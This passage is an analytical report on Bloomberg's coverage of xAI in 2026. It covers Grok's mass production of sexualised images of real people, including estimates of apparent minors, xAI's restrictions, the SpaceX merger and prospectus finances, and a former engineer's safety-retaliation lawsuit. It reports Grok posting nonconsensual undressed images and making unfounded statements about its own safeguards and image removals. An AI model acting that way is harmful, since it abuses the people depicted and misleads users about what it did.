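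xAI did not respond to Bloomberg. Grok did, in a sense, because users had asked it about the images and it had posted that it had identified "lapses in safeguards". That is weak evidence of anything inside xAI, since a chatbot can produce a plausible answer without any knowledge of what the engineers are doing. Bloomberg made clear that the chatbot had generated the post, and cited an xAI employee, Parsa Tajik, who had written that the team was looking at tighter guardrails. In May it had been less careful, and opened its story by reporting that Grok itself "blamed" unsanctioned changes.

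The story also quoted Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse material online. Smith wanted companies to test AI products "rigorously before they go to market" to make sure they cannot produce such images. This testing would address a different danger from the catastrophic ones that risk frameworks address.

### Genevieve Oh's count

Five days later, Bloomberg published findings from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher who had analysed the images that the @Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, the figure that other outlets repeated most, and calculated that 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualised. The other top five websites for such content averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. The full story is in The Star's *Musk’s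 Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*.

The count covers a single day, and the story does not explain how Oh classified the images. At 6,700 an hour, the day's total would be about 160,000 sexualised images, too many to check one by one, so she probably used software or a sample. Readers cannot tell what she counted as suggestive or how often her method misclassified images.

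Oh's category is also wider than Bloomberg's headline, which refers to "undressed images". A suggestive picture may show no real person, or one who agreed to it. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* observed that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own photos to attract attention. By 19 January, Bloomberg's coverage no longer made this distinction. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) stated that people had used Grok "thousands of times per hour to non-consensually de-clothe people". Oh's figure does not establish this, though it may be true.

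The comparison with other websites has the same weakness, because the 79 covers only undressing images while Grok's 6,700 includes suggestive ones. Bloomberg's wording leaves some doubt about whether 79 is the average for each site or the total for all five, though "averaged" fits the first reading better. If it is the average, the five sites together produced 395 an hour and Grok produced 17 times as many. If it is the total, Grok produced 85 times as many. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* took 79 as the total and rounded the ratio up to "almost 100 times".

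Later reports also changed other details of the analysis. Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for the whole 24 hours rather than per hour, which makes the rate 24 times too low. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dated the analysis to late December and gave the rate as "as many as 6,700" an hour.

Four other estimates give a better idea of whether Oh's number is plausible:

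- Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They put the total at a minimum of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued unsuccessfully in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of just over three million. It counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.
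- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, had Google's Gemini model classify 20,000 images and confirmed the results by hand on 100 of them.
- Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, counted only images it judged nonconsensual in the stream it observed, and called its estimate conservative.

The hourly rates for the first two come from dividing their totals by the hours covered.

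| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 11,400 |
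| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No estimate |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images | No estimate | About 60 |

Oh's hourly figure is lower than both of the large estimates, so "thousands an hour" is well supported and Bloomberg probably did not exaggerate the scale. Her 85% is not well supported, because it is well above every other share in the table. If it applies to the same day as her count, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the Times's data give an average of roughly 20,000. Oh may have captured only part of Grok's output, in which sexualised images were more common.

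All of these estimates cover only images that Grok posted publicly on X, not those people made privately in its app or on its website. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 overall. In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but not all of those were sexualised. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

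### Victims' accounts and Musk's position

Bloomberg's 7 January story also includes interviews with three women who could do little about the images. Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-medical student, had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. Bloomberg reviewed the images. Maddie and her friends reported them to X and got no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the two users, X replied that the post did not break its rules. The altered pictures were still up when Bloomberg published.

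An influencer known as BBJess said that other websites had finally started taking down fake nudes of her when Grok began producing many more. The images got worse after she criticised them on X. Mikomi, a costume performer who also posts erotica, said that some users treated her work as permission to sexualise her in ways she had not agreed to. One of them, knowing that she had survived cancer, asked Grok to make her bald. She told Bloomberg that blocking Grok did not work, and that she could not leave X because her income depended on it. Victims who complained to Grok often got an automated apology and a promise to remove the image, but many of the images stayed up.

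Musk wrote in response that users who had Grok produce illegal material would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X did not respond to Bloomberg, but a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot (2026) said that X removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts. This policy applies only after an image has been made, depends on X recognising the abuse when someone reports it, and does not cover images that are degrading but legal. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, argued that X was not "a passive publisher" in these cases because its own chatbot created the images.

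Brandie Nonnecke of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were making "a good-faith effort" to stop such images, and called xAI "more of a free-for-all". Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT refused a request to put real people in sexualised clothing, but no source compared how often each chatbot refused. Indicator cited a Wired finding that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make nonconsensual sexualised images. The clearest difference is that Grok posted its results directly on a large social network, often under the victim's own photo.

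According to Indicator, CNN reported that the surge followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools.

### xAI's restrictions and US oversight

xAI's first step was to charge for the feature. From 9 January, users needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images with Grok on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still let people generate pictures without subscribing. The change reduced the number of images but did not forbid any kind of image, and Indicator wrote that none of the regulators it had mentioned were impressed.

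On 14 January the company went further, announcing that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to all X users, including those who paid. Bloomberg's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), is broader than the company's statement, which concerned the Grok account on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could keep making sexual images in private on its app and website.

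AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January, compared with about half in late December. AI Forensics took this as a sign that some safeguards were working. Most of the drop must have come before the 14 January announcement, so the paywall, earlier unannounced changes or fading interest in the trend may explain it better than the new block does. AI Forensics could still get far more explicit images, including full nudity, on Grok's website and app than on X.

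Months later, Wired still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok.com, and xAI and X removed them after the magazine asked about them, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Bloomberg reported on 19 January that Grok had kept operating in the US with "limited government intervention" despite an outcry from regulators elsewhere. Conger and colleagues list the US among the countries that had opened investigations, but Grok could keep operating while under investigation. Senator Ted Cruz, who co-sponsored the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against nonconsensual intimate images, called many of the posts a "clear violation" of it. He also said he was encouraged by X's promise to take the matter seriously.

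Nonnecke had told Bloomberg that the Act makes platforms liable for producing and distributing such content, and that this was a good case for using it. Indicator was more doubtful, because the Act's requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours would not take effect until May 2026 and might not cover the pictures of women in bikinis that many users had asked Grok to make. The Act also leaves victims to find and report each image.

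## The SpaceX takeover, audited accounts and safety claims, 2026

Musk combined xAI with SpaceX less than three weeks after xAI stopped Grok from editing real people into bikinis on X. Bloomberg reported the deal on Monday 2 February 2026, and a statement signed by Musk on SpaceX's website confirmed it later that day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

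At those prices, xAI's owners would get a fifth of the combined company. xAI's price was $50 billion above the valuation Bloomberg had reported in September. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, as he had when xAI bought X, and SpaceX's later accounts classify both deals as "between entities under common control".

Bloomberg ran two analyses that week whose headlines seem to disagree. *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presented the deal as a way for xAI to develop more powerful models faster. A day later, *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX. Both can be right, because a cash-strapped rival becomes more dangerous once a richer company pays its bills. Both stories also mention Grok's sexualised images near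 the top as a business problem, which had overshadowed Grok's technical progress in the first account and brought regulators' scrutiny in the second.

### Departures and the rebuilding of xAI

Two of xAI's co-founders left in the second week of February. On 11 February, in a meeting he posted on X, Musk told staff that he was reorganising the company into four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four areas was devoted to safety, although safety staff could have worked in any of them.

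A month later, Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, also left, as did Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quoted a post in which Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Musk had spent two years dismissing Bloomberg's reports about xAI, but his own criticism of the company was harsher than any of them. He did not specify in that sentence what xAI had built wrongly.

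In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to use Grok for technical work because rival tools were better, and that certain xAI staff were coding with Anthropic's Claude instead. "Some" and "certain" could mean a handful of people or most of a department, so the story is better evidence of a problem than of its size. But Musk's response supports the story, since SpaceX had just arranged an option to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion.

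Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) cited an internal note of 8 June announcing that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite-internet service, would take over the team of several hundred experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. He replaced Diego Pasini, whom Bloomberg described as a college-aged engineer.

By then SpaceX itself had acknowledged to prospective shareholders that a tight labour market had made it harder to recruit engineers, particularly for AI, and that "continued turnover" could hurt morale.

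### What the prospectus shows

That warning appears in the prospectus, which SpaceX first made public on 20 May as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The figures below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June. The company-wide annual totals come from audited statements, but SpaceX labels its summary of segment results unaudited.

| AI segment, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
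|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 1,222 | 347 | -1,237 | -609 |
| Capital spending | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 | 7,723 |

Adjusted EBITDA is a company's own measure of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. The segment's 2025 revenue was $3.2 billion, up about 22% from 2024, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026).

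These numbers can't be compared directly with the ones Bloomberg published in 2025, because SpaceX restated its accounts as if it had owned both xAI and X throughout. The segment therefore includes X's advertising, subscriptions and costs. In 2023, the year xAI was founded, the segment spent less than half a billion dollars on equipment but had an operating loss of almost $4 billion. Most of that loss must have come from X.

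The measures also differ. Suppose xAI pays $1 billion for chips that it expects to last five years. Its cash burn rises by $1 billion at once, while its operating loss rises by $200 million a year. Unlike operating loss, net loss includes interest and tax. Bloomberg reported on cash burn in June 2025, and on both cash spending and net losses in January 2026. The prospectus summary gives neither for the AI segment.

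### Checking Bloomberg's figures

The best-supported claim is the burn rate of $1 billion a month, which Musk called "nonsense". Capital spending alone averaged $1.06 billion a month in 2025. Adding the negative EBITDA gives a rough cash outflow of $14 billion for the year, close to the $13 billion that xAI had forecast to potential lenders. This estimate leaves out interest and the timing of payments, and it includes X. X probably brought in cash, since the segment had positive EBITDA in 2023, when xAI had barely started. xAI alone may therefore have burned more than the combined figure.

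The prospectus also removes a reason to doubt the $13 billion forecast. The forecast required spending to rise steeply after September, which now looks likely. Spending was $7.8 billion in the first nine months, so a total of $14 billion for the year would mean about $6 billion in the fourth quarter. In the next quarter, the segment's capital spending alone was $7.7 billion.

The quarterly net losses Bloomberg reported, $1 billion and then $1.46 billion, are harder to reconcile with the annual figure. Subtracting them and the first quarter's operating loss of $936 million from that figure leaves almost $3 billion for the fourth quarter, more than the segment lost in the following quarter. X's losses or a one-off charge might explain the gap. The calculation can't confirm or refute Bloomberg's numbers because it mixes net and operating losses from two different sets of businesses.

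xAI's forecast of $500 million in revenue for 2025 also remains untested. Taking Emarketer's estimate of X's advertising, $2.26 billion, from the segment's $3.2 billion leaves about $940 million. That has to cover X's subscriptions and data sales as well as everything Grok earned. The segment results have no bearing on the $200 billion valuation of September 2025 or on Nvidia's reported $2 billion. None of the segment's figures contradicts a number that Bloomberg reported.

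The accounts support Bloomberg's description of the merger as a lifeline. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses made a combined operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion. AI also took 61% of the group's capital spending that year and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion. Calling the AI segment's revenue "scant" is fair only in comparison with the rest of the group, since the segment brought in about a sixth of total sales.

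Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Requires a Leap of Faith in AI, Musk and Mars* (2026) reported that SpaceX had run up "ballooning losses and debt after acquiring a cash-hungry startup". This order of events is slightly wrong, because SpaceX's $4.9 billion net loss for 2025 came before the acquisition and appears in its accounts because of the restatement. The comparison with 2024, when the combined companies made a profit of $791 million, is still fair because both years include xAI and X.

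### Grok's risks in the prospectus

Musk once presented truth-seeking as a way to make AI safe. In the prospectus, SpaceX lists a "Truth-Seeking AI Model" among its commercial strengths and discusses safety mainly as a financial risk to shareholders.

Wired gave the most detailed account of these passages, quoting SpaceX's warning about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce racier images and ruder speech with fewer filters. SpaceX said it had designed them for "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". It warned that they could lead to explicit content, misinformation, "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" and harm to its reputation, among other risks. It also disclosed class actions and investigations in the US and abroad into whether people had used Grok to make sexualised images of apparent minors. It added that it could face more penalties,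 including the loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

Companies must list their risks before selling shares, and SpaceX listed some that were more immediate than the remote ones lawyers tend to include. They involved features SpaceX had chosen to sell and harm that Grok had already caused in January.

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses as of December 2025. The reserve covers the whole company, and Wired wrote only that some of the losses could stem from complaints about Grok's images. Most of those images did not yet exist when SpaceX set the amount, so it may not reflect the claims that followed. Even if the whole reserve were for Grok, it would equal about 4% of what the AI segment spent on equipment that year.

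The lawsuits were moving slowly. In one, three X users sued xAI over deepfakes, and by the summer the two sides were still arguing about which court should hear the case. KQED reported that xAI was relying on a clause in X's terms that sends disputes to Texas. xAI said the three users had agreed by clicking "Got it" on a notice. Their lawyers replied that X had changed its terms during the lawsuit and that xAI had not shown that the users accepted them.

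### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On 9 June, three days before the planned share sale, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, fired him in September 2025 for pressing the company to make Grok safer.

Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees, and built its software for collecting training data. He says he complained in December 2024 that safety had too few resources, and warned in January 2025 that Grok could give usable advice on making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed testing more strictly for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and later responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless".

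Two other allegations would matter beyond Kim's own dismissal:

- In August 2025, Kim says, Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU rules required, and Musk had to step in.
- Kim also disputes xAI's explanation for the "MechaHitler" posts. The company blamed old code, while he blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model. His version fits the prompt change that PolitiFact reported at the time.

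Most reports highlighted that Ba fired Kim on 15 September, in the week when Kim planned to present his safety work to xAI's leaders. The timing suggests an attempt to keep the work from them, although Kim says in his complaint that he had already presented his findings on racial and political bias to Musk, and had updated him again three days before the firing. Kim portrays Musk as wanting proper safety testing and Ba as ignoring him. But he also says that he wrote to Musk on the night he was fired to ask for his job back, and that Musk never answered.

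Kim has money at stake, since he claims that xAI fired him partly to stop him from receiving shares it had promised. His most important witness is Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who also directs the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit. Kim says he phoned Hendrycks during the meeting with Ba, and that Hendrycks objected to the firing. Still, much of Kim's account should be checkable. He says he sent a written report to xAI's lawyers in August, and he names the people who heard his complaints. xAI's personnel records could show whether most of the safety team left after he did, as he says.

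xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report ran as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that no court had tested the claims, and that still appears to be true.

Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council on 16 October. SpaceX attended only after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported that Kim also said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. Asked about his dismissal, SpaceX's Gabriela Castillo Madrid replied, "I do not know about that incident." Council speaker Julie Menin told reporters she believed this was a lie under oath. A government relations manager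 might not know the details of one dismissal, but the lawsuit had been in the news for four months. SpaceX gave the council neither a denial nor another explanation. Menin called the company's testimony "simply unacceptable" in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) appeared on the day Kim filed his lawsuit, two days before Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The Verge had interviewed former staff about safety at xAI in February, the same month Bloomberg was first to report the merger. Bloomberg's clearest original contribution on safety remains its January story, which drew on outside researcher Genevieve Oh's count of Grok's images and interviews with women whose pictures strangers had altered. Kim's account and The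 Verge's interviews came from people who had worked inside the company, the kind of source Bloomberg used for many of its reports on xAI's finances.

### The share sale and the company in late 2026

SpaceX aimed to raise up to $75 billion in its IPO at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* cited Bloomberg as reporting that analysts had found a valuation above $1.25 trillion hard to justify, and that large pension funds in New York and California disliked a share structure that would leave Musk with 85.1% of the votes. The IPO went ahead in June. A headline carried in the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* called it a "blockbuster" that had made Musk the first trillionaire.

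The prospectus showed that SpaceX had the right, but no obligation, to buy Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If it decided not to buy, it would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services, a total of $10 billion. The Decoder reported that SpaceX planned to complete the purchase within 30 days of the share sale.

SpaceX also told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but the flagship model it released in August was Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The title uses the name SpaceXAI, which the company had adopted in July.

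The larger change was in how the data centres made money. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus 2, with lower fees for the first two months. That is more chips than xAI was reportedly buying for the whole of Colossus 2 in October 2025. The rent comes to $15 billion a year, almost five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. In the first quarter of 2026 the segment, which includes X, took in $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

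Lange (2026) reported in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that Google was also renting capacity by October. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported talks with Microsoft over the summer and said Musk had been reluctant at first. The expansion still relied on gas turbines. The Decoder found that SpaceX planned in its prospectus to spend $2.8 billion on them over three years, including $2 billion on the mobile kind at issue in the NAACP's lawsuit.

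In 2025, Bloomberg reported on investors betting that xAI could use Nvidia chips to build a successful chatbot. By late 2026, much of the return on those chips depended on Grok's competitors. Either Anthropic or SpaceX could end their agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months.
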